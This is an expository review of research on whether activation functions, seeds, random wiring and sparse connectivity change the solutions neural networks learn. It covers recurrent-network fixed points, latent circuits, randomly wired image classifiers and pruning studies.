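Some evidence that activation functions affect what a network learns comes from ensembles, groups of networks that combine their answers. An ensemble improves on its members only if they make different mistakes. *Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks Trained with Different Activation Functions* (2019) reports that image networks differing only in activation function made better ensembles than groups of ReLU networks did, although no single function was consistently best. Networks with different activation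 functions therefore probably share fewer mistakes than ReLU networks do. However, the experimenters started with pretrained models and changed their activation functions, so the result may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

Another indirect measure uses adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. If an attack designed for one network also fools another, the two probably draw similar boundaries between classes. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) applied this test to 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. They estimated how much each of 13 design features contributed to the similarity of a pair. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. Activation functions mattered less, about as much as normalization or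 the design of the input layer. But they compared existing models rather than changing one part at a time. Among those models, GELU often comes with transformers and ReLU with convolutional networks, so the effects of activation function and network type are hard to separate.

The activation function also affects the seed baseline. In *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks*, Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020) at Google trained the same design repeatedly and measured how far the copies' predicted probabilities for individual examples differed. ReLU copies differed more than copies with smooth functions. The researchers attribute this to the jump in ReLU's slope from 0 to 1, which can lock units into different states early in training, depending on the order of the examples. Making the bend more gradual usually improved reproducibility but reduced accuracy somewhat, although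 the most accurate setting on their data was a smooth curve, not ReLU. A fair comparison of ReLU and GELU networks therefore needs a separate seed baseline for each, since GELU networks may agree with one another more than ReLU networks do.

The choice of activation function matters less when the training data largely determine what the network learns. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) describes an extreme case. When noise almost completely obscures the training images, networks learn to compare each input with the average image of every class. Changing the activation function changes some constants in this rule but otherwise hardly affects it.

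Networks with different activation functions need not converge on the same predictions far from their training data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) trained networks to separate two classes, then tested them on inputs increasingly far from the data. The probability that ReLU networks gave their predicted class approached 1, while for tanh networks it leveled off near 0.8, as expected from units with bounded output. Both were overconfident, since a network with no relevant data should give a probability close to 0.5.

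## Equal performance from different internal solutions

Far from their training data, ReLU and tanh networks can differ even when both have learned the same classes. The difference might lie only in how large their outputs grow, or the networks might do the task by different internal means. Much of the evidence on this comes from recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. A recurrent network keeps a state $h_t$, the list of its units' values at step $t$, and updates it from the previous state and the current input $x_t$:

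$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Neuroscientists train such networks on tasks borrowed from animal experiments and treat the networks' internal solutions as hypotheses about the brain. They have often assumed that the choice of activation function doesn't affect those hypotheses.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks and compared them to see what depends on design. They used a plain recurrent network and three gated designs, in which additional units control how much of the old state each update keeps. They combined these four designs with ReLU or tanh, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and trained each of the 96 configurations from 30 seeds. The flip-flop task was to remember whether the last pulse on each of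 three channels was +1 or −1. The sine wave task was to produce a wave of a requested frequency. The integration task was to add up one of two noisy input streams, chosen by a context signal, and ignore the other.

The networks reached low error, except for one gated design that did not train well with ReLU on the sine waves. But their representations grouped by design and activation function. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured this with a measure related to CKA, and CKA itself gave similar results. On the integration task, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks, so the similarity score was more sensitive to the activation function than to whether a network could do the task.

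### Fixed points

The networks looked much more alike when Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their fixed points. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged as long as the input stays the same:

$$h^{*} = F(h^{*}, x)$$

It is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

A single tanh unit that excites itself, with the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, shows how fixed points can store information. With no input, the unit has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. Each step multiplies a small displacement from a fixed point by the slope of the update there, $2(1 - h^{*2})$. The slope is 2 at 0 and about 0.17 at the outer two points, so only the outer two are stable. A unit at −0.96 stays there until a pulse arrives. If the pulse is an input of 3 for one step, the state jumps to 0.80, moves to 0.92 and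 settles at 0.96, which records that the last pulse was positive.

Three such units can do the flip-flop task. Together they have eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, at the corners of a cube. Another 19 fixed points, each with at least one unit at 0, are unstable and lie between the corners.

Trained networks of every design typically developed this kind of arrangement, with stable points at the corners and unstable points that direct activity from one corner to another. To compare networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each one 100 times near each fixed point, recorded which fixed point it moved to, and turned the results into a graph. The graphs were very similar across designs and activation functions. In the sine-wave task, every network had one fixed point in the middle of each loop that its activity traced, and this arrangement also did not vary systematically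 with design.

The integration task was a partial exception. The fixed points formed an approximate line, and a network stored its running total as a position along it. How neighboring points connected depended on the activation function but little on the kind of network.

### Inhibiting or saturating a distractor

Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, suspected that the differences in geometry reflected different ways of solving a task. They trained networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units. Their sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-7.5x})$, rises from 0 to 1. Networks with each activation function had either unrestricted connections or connections that obeyed Dale's law, under which each neuron, as in the brain's cortex, either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. For each of these six designs, they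 trained 100 networks of 100 units to similar performance and analyzed the best 50. The other 50 gave similar results.

In the main task, a network received evidence for "left" or "right" from two sources, labeled motion and color, and had to decide between them using only the source indicated by a context signal. The second task was to judge whether a number was above 0.5, and the third was to reproduce a briefly presented number after a delay.

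On the decision task, ReLU and sigmoid networks resembled each other more than either resembled tanh networks. Activity in ReLU and sigmoid networks stayed near its starting point until the evidence arrived, whereas activity in tanh networks separated by context immediately. The stable fixed points of ReLU and sigmoid networks formed clusters for left and right choices. In tanh networks, they spread over two sheets, one for each context, and their positions still reflected much of the irrelevant evidence. Dale's law affected the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not the tanh networks.

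Some of these differences don't come from learning. Activity differed between activation functions even in networks with random or shuffled connections, although training widened the gap. The fixed points are better evidence of differences in learning, because they hardly differed between designs in random and shuffled networks.

To find out how the networks ignored the irrelevant source, Tolmachev and Engel fitted a latent circuit to each of the ten best networks of every design. A latent circuit is a much smaller recurrent network, here with eight units and the same activation function as the original. It must perform the same task and reproduce the large network's activity through a linear mapping. The circuits accounted for 71% to 92% of the variation in activity, depending on the design, and 95% to 97% of the variation in output.

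The fitted circuits showed two mechanisms. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context signal inhibits the units that receive irrelevant evidence, which keeps them silent. In tanh networks, the context signal drives those units up to the flat part of the tanh curve, where more input barely changes their output, and drives the relevant units down toward −1. The table shows a unit's output for a stimulus of strength $s$ when the context signal has a strength of 2.

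| Stimulus $s$ | ReLU, relevant: ReLU($s$) | ReLU, irrelevant: ReLU($s$ − 2) | tanh, relevant: tanh($s$ − 2) | tanh, irrelevant: tanh($s$ + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.964 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.762 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.762 | 1.000 |

Apart from noise, no stimulus in training was stronger than 1, and both mechanisms work in that range. The inhibited ReLU unit outputs 0. The two tanh units cancel when there is no stimulus, and a stimulus of 1 moves the relevant unit by 0.20 but the irrelevant one by only 0.03. Only the tanh mechanism still works against a distractor of strength 3. The distractor makes the inhibited ReLU unit output 1, as much as a relevant stimulus of strength 1 would, whereas the saturated tanh unit changes by only about 0.005 between strengths 1 and 3.

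Tolmachev and Engel confirmed the prediction in the full networks. This check matters because a latent circuit, like any simplified model, can fit familiar activity without capturing the mechanism that produces it. When they made the irrelevant evidence stronger than in training, it biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks, so networks with similar scores gave different answers to the same out-of-distribution inputs. The tanh solution is more robust, but the ReLU and sigmoid networks behave more like people, who also make more errors when irrelevant information conflicts with the task, as when they name the ink color of a word that spells a different color.

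The results on latent circuits and strong distractors come only from the decision task. On the other two tasks, activity and fixed points again grouped by activation function, which had a much larger effect than Dale's law. Sigmoid networks were less clearly similar to ReLU networks on these two tasks, so two activation functions may lead to similar solutions on one task and different ones on another.

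The sigmoid result needs some care, because a sigmoid is a rescaled and shifted tanh:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} = \frac{1 + \tanh(x/2)}{2}$$

If every unit and output had an adjustable bias, a sigmoid network could copy any tanh network exactly. In the decision task, the units had no biases, and the input and output weights could not be negative. The difference between the sigmoid and tanh networks therefore reflects what training finds under these restrictions, not a general limit on what sigmoid units can compute.

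In tiny networks, the choice between ReLU and sigmoid may have little effect on which functions a network can perform. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) compares ReLU and sigmoid versions of all 64 ways to wire three neurons without self-connections. It measures how well each network can perform each of the 256 yes-or-no functions of three bits. The ReLU and sigmoid results agreed in 99.4% of cases. But three bits allow only eight inputs, so this test has no counterpart to the strong distractor.

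### What shared fixed points leave out

In response to the 2019 result, Tolmachev and Engel argue that networks can share a topology and still differ in geometry. The graphs show which fixed points lead to which, but not where they lie. For example, two units can both have stable states at −1 and 1, with an unstable state between them at 0 in the first unit and at 0.8 in the second. Their graphs are identical, but a pulse that moves the state from −1 to 0.5 causes the first unit to continue to 1 and the second to return to −1.

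They add that the topology wasn't universal even in 2019, since it differed between ReLU and tanh networks on the integration task, which closely resembles their own decision task. Networks that share a topology can also require different circuits. One tanh unit can store a bit, as in the example above, but one ReLU unit cannot hold two stable states, so a ReLU network needs several units for each bit of the flip-flop task.

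Replacing an activation function with a very similar one should not have such effects. Tolmachev and Engel find it hard to imagine a task that would separate ReLU from softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, when $\beta$ is large, because the two functions are then nearly identical. By the same reasoning, replacing ReLU with GELU should usually matter less than replacing it with tanh, though they did not test GELU.

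### Why tanh layers reflect the labels

The contrast between ReLU and tanh also appears in networks without recurrence. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of random inputs into two classes, with clusters 1 and 2 in one class and clusters 3 and 4 in the other. The label was easy to read from the hidden layer with either activation function. As training went on, a linear classifier could more easily recover groupings that the network had not learned, such as clusters 1 and 3 against 2 and 4, from ReLU networks, but less easily from tanh networks. The tanh layer came to reflect the labels, while the ReLU layer kept more of the structure of the inputs.

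The explanation lies in how training changes a hidden unit's input weights $w$. With $x_i$ as the center of cluster $i$, each update is proportional to

$$\Delta w = \sum_i \epsilon_i\, \phi'(w \cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ combines the network's error on cluster $i$ with the unit's output weight, and $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. Suppose that clusters 1 and 2 have equal, positive $\epsilon$, and that the unit's summed input is 2 for cluster 1 and −0.5 for cluster 2. The slope of ReLU is 1 for cluster 1 and 0 for cluster 2, so the update strengthens only the response to cluster 1, which the unit already favored. The slope of tanh is 0.07 for cluster 1 and 0.79 for cluster 2. The update therefore mostly raises the response to cluster 2, and the unit comes to treat the two clusters alike. ReLU units specialize in particular inputs, while tanh units take on the label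 that the inputs share.

The cause might be that tanh levels off on both sides, or that it is nearly straight around zero. Alleman and colleagues separated these properties by clipping ReLU at 1, which made it level off on both sides but kept its corner at zero. Networks with the clipped function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU to make it straight around zero had only a modest effect.

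The analysis relies on simplifications, such as fixed output weights and equal errors on all clusters, but the result held when Alleman and colleagues also trained the output weights. It also held in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers and in two convolutional networks trained on photographs, although the size of the effect varied. The effect weakened when the inputs were noisy, because tanh networks then behaved more like ReLU networks. It disappeared when the classes occupied opposite corners of a square, because no single layer can then reduce the inputs to their labels.

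These differences can matter when someone reuses a trained network. A layer organized around the labels makes it easier to generalize from a few examples when the new task uses the same distinctions, but a layer that has discarded everything except the labels is less useful for a task that depends on other features of the input.

The two studies do not support a simple rule about the shape of activation functions. Tolmachev and Engel's sigmoid levels off on both sides, like the clipped ReLU, yet on the decision task it led to the same mechanism as ReLU. Which property of the function matters evidently depends partly on the task and the restrictions on the weights.

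Sometimes the activation function changes the details of a solution without changing the method. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one layer of ReLU units to add two numbers modulo 97. Earlier researchers had found that networks do this with weights that form smooth waves. Each unit has one input wave for each number, both with the same frequency, and the phase of its output wave is the sum of their phases. Swaroop's networks followed the same phase rule, but their input weights formed nearly square waves.

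Tests of hand-built networks suggest why. With 64 ReLU units, accuracy was 44% for square input waves and 37% for cosine waves. With 64 units that squared their input, it was 80% for square waves and 96% for cosine waves. The better waveform therefore depends on the activation function, even when the algorithm is the same, but the accuracy gap shrinks as the networks get wider. With 512 units, accuracy was nearly perfect for both waveforms with either function.

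### Different solutions from one design

Networks of identical design can also reach different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings behaved alike in training but fell into a few qualitatively different types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise reports several internal structures for the same task and training objective.

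Researchers call this variety solution degeneracy. Huang, Singh and colleagues measured it in 3,400 plain tanh recurrent networks on four tasks, usually with 50 seeds per condition (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024). They stopped training at a set error so that the networks they compared performed about equally well. They then measured how much the networks varied in how their activity evolved over time, in their recurrent weights after the best possible renumbering of units, and in the size of their errors on trials with twice the usual length or delay. The table shows how four factors affected each kind of variation.

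| Factor increased | Activity over time | Weights | Error on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the task | Less varied | More varied | Less varied |
| Feature learning | Less varied | More varied | More varied |
| Number of units | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |
| Penalties that favor sparse or low-rank weights | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |

Feature learning is the change that training makes to a network's initially random internal features. Wider networks often change these features less, so Huang and colleagues held the amount of feature learning constant when they varied the number of units.

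Harder tasks leave fewer workable patterns of activity, which fits the lower variation in the table's first row. More feature learning also made activity more similar across networks, but their errors on longer trials varied more, possibly because they had fitted the training trials too closely. So networks with similar activity on familiar inputs can still behave differently on unfamiliar ones. The table's last column understates the differences in behavior because it compares only the size of each network's error.

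On some tasks, changing the seed produces almost no variety. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 tanh networks on the integration task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All of them found the usual solution, in which activity moves along a line of fixed points. To find out whether other solutions existed, Qian and Pehlevan trained a new network with a penalty for resembling an old one:

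$$L' = L + \lambda\, S(R_{\text{new}}, R_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary error, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $S$ measures how well a linear map can predict the old network's activity from the new network's. The comparison leaves out the part of the activity that directly produces the output, since two networks that do the task must share that part. A third network can then train with penalties for resembling either of the first two.

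The penalized networks did the task without the usual fixed points, storing information in oscillating activity instead. The same happened on the flip-flop task and on a task that required remembering an angle. Under ordinary conditions these networks usually did somewhat worse than standard ones, so the results aren't evidence that all solutions are equally good. They did better under some difficult conditions. One beat the standard networks on the angle task when noise and memory demand were both high, but did clearly worse when memory demand was low. The same network design allows both kinds of solution, but ordinary training seldom produces the oscillating kind.

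A simpler model makes it possible to work out why training prefers one solution to another. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a recurrent network with no activation function at all. It receives a number $z$ as a brief pulse and has to output $z$ after a delay $\tau$. If $W$ holds the recurrent weights, $b$ the input weights and $c$ the output weights, the network does this perfectly whenever

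$$c^{\mathsf T} e^{(W-I)\tau}\, b = 1$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a single equation for a large number of weights, so it has infinitely many solutions. In one of them, the pulse enters a single pattern of activity that sustains itself, and the output reads that pattern at the end of the delay. In another, the pulse travels along a chain of units, each driving the next, and grows until it reaches the output at the right moment.

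For delays at least as long as a lone unit's activity takes to fade, the self-sustaining pattern needs the smallest weights, and training from small starting weights finds a solution close to it. The chain needs larger weights but much less total activity, because most of its units are quiet most of the time. When a designer penalizes both large weights and activity, the best length for a simplified chain is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/4}\tau^{3/4}$, where $\lambda$ is now the penalty on large weights relative to the penalty on activity. Dividing $\lambda$ by 16 therefore doubles the best length if $\tau$ stays fixed.

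The two solutions give the same answer at the end of the delay for every $z$, but noise inside the network harms the chain far more because the chain amplifies the noise along with the signal. In networks of this type, the activity that varies most has relatively little influence on the answer, while weak activity early in the chain has a lot. A measure such as CKA, which gives more weight to activity that varies more, could therefore miss the part of the representation that matters most to the output.

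Tolmachev and Engel compared 50 networks per design and found that networks with the same activation function resembled one another more than they resembled networks with a different one. The activation function therefore affected the solutions beyond the variation that random seeds produce within one design.

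## Connecting units and layers at random

Researchers have replaced carefully designed wiring with random wiring and often lost little accuracy, even though wiring determines which values reach each unit and so might seem more likely than the activation function to affect what a network learns.

"Random" can refer to different parts of a network. In a randomly wired network, whole operations, such as convolutions, are connected to one another at random, and training sets the weights inside each operation. In a random sparse network, the layers keep their usual order, but only a random subset of the connections between individual units exists, and training sets the weights of that subset. In a network with random weights, training never adjusts the weights, so anything the network learns must lie in its connections.

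### Random graphs of convolutions

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, built image classifiers from random graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. They used three standard recipes, usually with 32 nodes:

- Erdős–Rényi, ER(*P*), joins each pair of nodes with probability *P*, whatever the other pairs do.
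- Barabási–Albert, BA(*M*), starts with *M* nodes and adds the rest one at a time. Each new node gets *M* edges to existing nodes, preferably to those that already have many, so hubs form.
- Watts–Strogatz, WS(*K*, *P*), arranges the nodes in a ring and joins each to its *K*/2 nearest neighbors on either side. It then redirects each edge to a random node with probability *P*, which creates shortcuts across the ring.

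The edges have no direction at first, but data in an image classifier must flow one way. Xie and colleagues therefore numbered the nodes and pointed every edge from the lower number to the higher, so that no path can return to its starting node. The numbering was random for ER, followed the order of adding nodes for BA, and ran clockwise for WS. Node $j$ then computes

$$y_j = \mathrm{BN}\Big(\mathrm{Conv}_j\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \to j} \sigma(a_{ij})\, y_i\Big)\Big)\Big)$$

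The sum runs over all nodes with an edge into $j$. Training sets the numbers $a_{ij}$, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weights positive. The convolution applies the same 3 × 3 grid of weights at every position in the image, and BN is a normalization step. Node $j$ sends its result along all its outgoing edges. An extra input node feeds every node that has no incoming edge, and an extra output node averages the results of every node that has no outgoing edge. Since each edge adds only one number, networks with different graphs have almost the same size and need almost the same computation.

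Each random graph forms one stage of the network. From one stage to the next, the image resolution halves and the number of channels (values per image position) doubles, as in ordinary image networks. Xie and colleagues trained the networks from scratch on ImageNet. They sampled five graphs for each generator setting and averaged the results. The table compares the WS networks with hand-designed ones that need about the same computation.

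| Network | Accuracy (%) | Weights (millions) | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 25.6 | 4.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 78.4 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Random wiring | 79.0 | 31.9 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.8 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.5 | 44.2 | 8.0 |
| Random wiring, wider | 80.1 | 61.5 | 7.9 |

The random networks had 25% to 38% more weights than the ResNets. Their training also included a regularization method designed for them, which occasionally dropped a random edge. The comparison shows that good accuracy on ImageNet doesn't require hand-designed wiring, but because of these differences it doesn't establish that random wiring is better.

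In a smaller version of the experiment, the accuracies of five graphs from the same generator usually had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Retraining a single ResNet-50 with different random seeds typically gives 0.1 to 0.2, so drawing a new graph adds little variation. The choice of generator mattered more, with WS(4, 0.75) averaging 73.8% and BA(1) averaging 70.7%. In a BA(1) graph, every node after the first has exactly one incoming edge, so no node combines the results of several others until the final average, which may explain the lower score. Ring graphs with no redirected edges also did worse than every redirected version with the same *K*.

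Much of the design was not random. Xie and colleagues stress that their networks have built-in assumptions, since the generator determines which kinds of graphs are likely. They also kept the convolutions, normalization and sequence of stages. When they replaced the convolution in every node with a different one, or with pooling (taking the maximum or average of neighboring positions) followed by a 1 × 1 convolution, the generators kept roughly the same ranking. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.98, so the effect of wiring was largely independent of the operation.

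The trained weights, however, depend on the particular graph. Xie and colleagues deleted one node or edge at a time from trained networks and tested them without further training. In WS networks, deleting a node with many outgoing edges reduced accuracy more, on average, than deleting one with few. Deleting an edge generally reduced accuracy less when the node it led to had many other inputs.

These experiments compare only accuracy. Two of the random networks each scored 79.1%, so by Klabunde and colleagues' bounds they could disagree on none of the images or on as many as about 42%. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 have high error consistency despite their different wiring, which suggests that the random networks would disagree on far fewer images than that maximum.

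Random wiring has also worked outside image recognition. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Climate Model Emulation*, Yik, Silva and colleagues (2022) predicted the temperature and rainfall that a large climate simulation would produce. They took three kinds of network and replaced the usual chain of fully connected layers with layers that received input from randomly chosen earlier layers. Across 24 combinations of network, size and predicted quantity, random wiring significantly reduced the error in 14 and increased it in one. The largest improvement, 30.4%, was in the simplest networks. The random networks had connections that skip layers and the plain chains did not, so the gain may come from the skips rather than their random placement. Yik and colleagues compared the networks' error scores but not their individual predictions.

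### Random connections between units

To make a random sparse network, the designer takes an ordinary network and, before training, draws a mask $m$ with a 0 or 1 for every weight. The network uses $w \odot m$ in place of $w$, so weights masked with 0 stay at zero throughout training. The sparsity $s$ is the share of weights removed. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) drew random masks in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* by giving every weight a random number between 0 and 1 and removing the weights with the lowest numbers. At 90% sparsity, a unit with 500 inputs keeps about 50 of them.

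Frankle and colleagues found that randomly masked versions of two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, matched the full networks' accuracy only up to about 20% sparsity. When they instead trained each full network, removed its smallest weights and trained the rest again, accuracy held up to 93.1% sparsity for VGG-16 and 96.5% for ResNet-18. Very sparse networks can therefore do the task, but a random draw is unlikely to produce a suitable one.

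Several methods are designed to find a better mask before training. One of them, SNIP, scores each weight by $|g\,w|$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Frankle and colleagues took the masks from four such methods and shuffled the positions of the connections within each layer, keeping the number in each layer the same. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for all four, so the useful information in these masks was how many connections each layer should keep.

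Suppose that one layer has 1,000 weights, the next has 9,000, and the designer keeps only 1,000 of them in total. A uniform random mask keeps about 100 in the small layer and 900 in the large one. A method that protects small layers might keep 500 in each. If the shuffling result holds, any random 500 in each layer would do about as well as those the method picked.

Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, studied why shuffling a pruning mask chosen before training has little effect on accuracy, and found that it hardly changed the distribution of the remaining weights. Shuffling did reduce accuracy when the mask came from a trained network. The connections in a layer are roughly interchangeable before training, but training makes them different, and a mask chosen afterwards depends on those differences.

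The 20% limit is not general. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, trained randomly masked networks from scratch and found that they could match their dense (unmasked) equivalents. The paper identifies network size as one of two key factors. *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why width should help: a random sparse network can represent whatever a dense one can if it is wider by a logarithmic factor.

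A simple count shows where a logarithm can come from. Suppose the sparse network has $k$ copies of a unit, and a particular connection to each copy survives with probability $1-s$. The chance that all the copies lose it is $s^k$. To keep that chance below 1%, the network needs 7 copies at 50% sparsity and 44 at 90%, since

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 100}{\ln(1/s)}$$

This argument covers only what a network can represent, while *On the Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Randomly Pruned Neural Networks* (2022) covers training. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another, and in extremely wide networks it largely determines which function the network learns. As width grows toward infinity, the kernel of a randomly pruned network approaches that of the dense network, apart from scaling factors. Very wide pruned and dense networks should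 therefore learn much the same function, including on inputs outside the training set. This is a stronger conclusion than equal accuracy, but it holds only in the infinite-width limit, which real networks don't reach.

A network can also start with a random mask and revise it during training. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) began with 1% of the possible connections in three layers of 1,000 units each. After every pass through the data, they deleted the weakest connections and added as many new ones, either at random or using a link-prediction rule. The rule made learning faster, but final accuracy was about the same on three of four sets of small images and only slightly higher with the rule on the fourth. The two kinds of network still differed internally, since those with random regrowth lost less accuracy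 when the researchers removed weak connections after training.

### Sparse language models

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, applied a similar procedure to transformers, removing the smallest weights and adding connections at random during training. They did 500 training runs at sparsities from 0 to 93.75%. Unlike Frankle and colleagues, they held the number of nonzero weights fixed, so a sparser network was also a larger one. At 75% sparsity, for example, a network with 120 million nonzero weights has room for 480 million. As sparsity rose, the loss on unseen text fell slightly and then leveled off or rose a little. According to the formula they fitted to the results, the loss is lowest at 45% to 50% sparsity.

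Sparse models also gained more from repeated data. In the fitted formula, $U$ distinct tokens that the model reads once and then repeats $R$ more times are worth

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

fresh tokens, where $R^{*}$ is 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. Sixteen passes through the same text are therefore worth about 5.3 passes' worth of fresh text to a dense model and 7.1 to a sparse one. With 1.3 billion distinct tokens, the formula predicts that a sparse model with 0.68 billion nonzero weights can match the best dense model, which has 2.6 billion, using about an eighth of the computation. This counts only operations on nonzero weights, and current hardware often can't skip the others efficiently.

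Because the masks kept changing, these experiments show little about fixed random wiring. Other recent work on sparse transformers adds dense computation to make up for what sparsity loses. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) tested Llama models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, setting some of the models' internal values to zero in a regular pattern. This slightly worsened loss and accuracy, and mixing in dense training steps recovered the difference. The best mixture had one dense step per sparse step for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger. *Compression Trinity* (2026) reports that adding small dense corrections, called low-rank adapters, can help with both fixed and changing masks.

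Frankle, Sulyok and Wu, each with colleagues, measured accuracy or loss. They did not count how often a sparse network gives the same answer as a dense one, so the claim that the two learn the same function rests on theory about very wide networks.

### Wiring that does the work of weights

In all the networks so far, training could adjust the weights to suit the wiring. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, instead searched for wiring that performs a task when every connection has the same weight, whatever that weight is.

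The search starts with a population of very small networks, each with a few connections from inputs to outputs. It tests each network with six weight values from −2 to 2, using one value at a time for all connections, and ranks the networks by performance and by how few connections they have. It then makes new networks from the best ones by inserting a unit, adding a connection or changing a unit's activation function, and repeats these steps over many generations.

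The resulting networks could swing up and balance a pole, steer a simulated two-legged walker and drive a car in a simple racing game. The walker's network had 210 connections, compared with 2,804 in a standard one. Gaier and Ha also found a network for classifying MNIST's handwritten digits. A conventional network with random weights gets about 10% of these digits right.

| Weights in the MNIST network | Accuracy (%) |
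|---|---|
| One random value for all connections | 82.0 |
| Several shared values, with a vote on the answer | 91.6 |
| The best shared value | 91.9 |
| A separately trained value for each connection | 94.2 |

A small convolutional network with trained weights reaches 99.3%, so the method is not competitive for image recognition. But with this method, much of the network's function evidently comes from its wiring.

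However, the networks fail when each connection gets its own random weight, which Gaier and Ha attribute mainly to inconsistent signs. Suppose a cart's position $x$, measured from the center of the track, reaches the motor through one unit that reverses the sign of its input. With a shared weight $w$, the motor receives $-w^2 x$, which pushes the cart back toward the center whether $w$ is 1.5 or −1.5. With separate weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the motor receives $-w_1 w_2 x$, and the cart accelerates off the track if the weights have opposite signs.

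The size of the shared weight also changes the network's answers. Gaier and Ha report accuracy for each digit separately, and no single weight value was best for all ten. Accuracy per digit is a finer comparison than overall accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often two values give the same answer. A vote among several values was more accurate than one random value, which also implies that different values lead to different mistakes.

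The search chose the wiring and activation functions of these networks by testing them on the task, so neither is random, and the search did the job that weight training usually does. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes another way to learn without changing weights. Each connection in a standard network gets its own random weight, which stays fixed. Training then learns a score for each connection, and the network uses only the connections with the highest scores. Those connections work only with that particular set of weights. A network can thus store what it learns in its weights or in its wiring, and randomness in one does limited harm if training can adjust the other.

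### Wiring from brains and small circuits

Evolution and experience have shaped the wiring of brains, so that wiring might give a network a more useful inductive bias than random wiring would. Pircher, Pircher and colleagues (2021), in *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks*, turned the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* into a trainable recurrent network. It learned to recognize handwritten digits, a task the worm's wiring did not evolve for, with about 93% accuracy. But a random network built as its counterpart did about as well, with no statistically significant difference when both started without any pretrained structure.

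Measurements from a mouse's visual cortex had a much larger effect in Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*. They trained recurrent networks of 312 units on three decision tasks, with 20 runs for each design. Some networks started from weights based on how strongly pairs of real neurons were active together. Others had a penalty during training,

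$$\lambda\,\lVert W \odot D \odot C \rVert$$

where $D$ holds the distances between units and $C$ measures how easily signals pass between them through the network. The distances came either from the real neurons' positions or from an artificial grid. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Design | Choice from two cues | Direction of noisy motion | Respond or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
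| Plain network | 62.5 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Penalty, grid positions | 62.4 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Penalty, real positions | 62.8 | 81.2 | 93.9 |
| Penalty, real positions, activity-based starting weights | 91.7 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| The same, with the starting weights permuted | 95.0 | 86.6 | 95.1 |

Real positions helped on two tasks, and the activity-based starting weights helped most overall. Permuting those weights among the neurons did not hurt performance, a result similar to that of the shuffled masks. When Shakiba and colleagues instead kept the same connections but drew new weights from the same overall distribution, performance clearly declined. These two results are hard to reconcile, so it remains unclear which property of the starting weights is useful.

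The measured wiring played a limited part because it entered through the training penalty and did not fix which connections could exist. Training lasted only ten epochs (passes through the training data), after which the plain networks were still at chance on two tasks. Plain recurrent networks learned comparable decisions in Tolmachev and Engel's experiments, so some of the benefit may be faster learning. Shakiba and colleagues compared accuracy and the structure of the trained weights, not individual answers, so the study doesn't show whether equally accurate designs make the same decisions.

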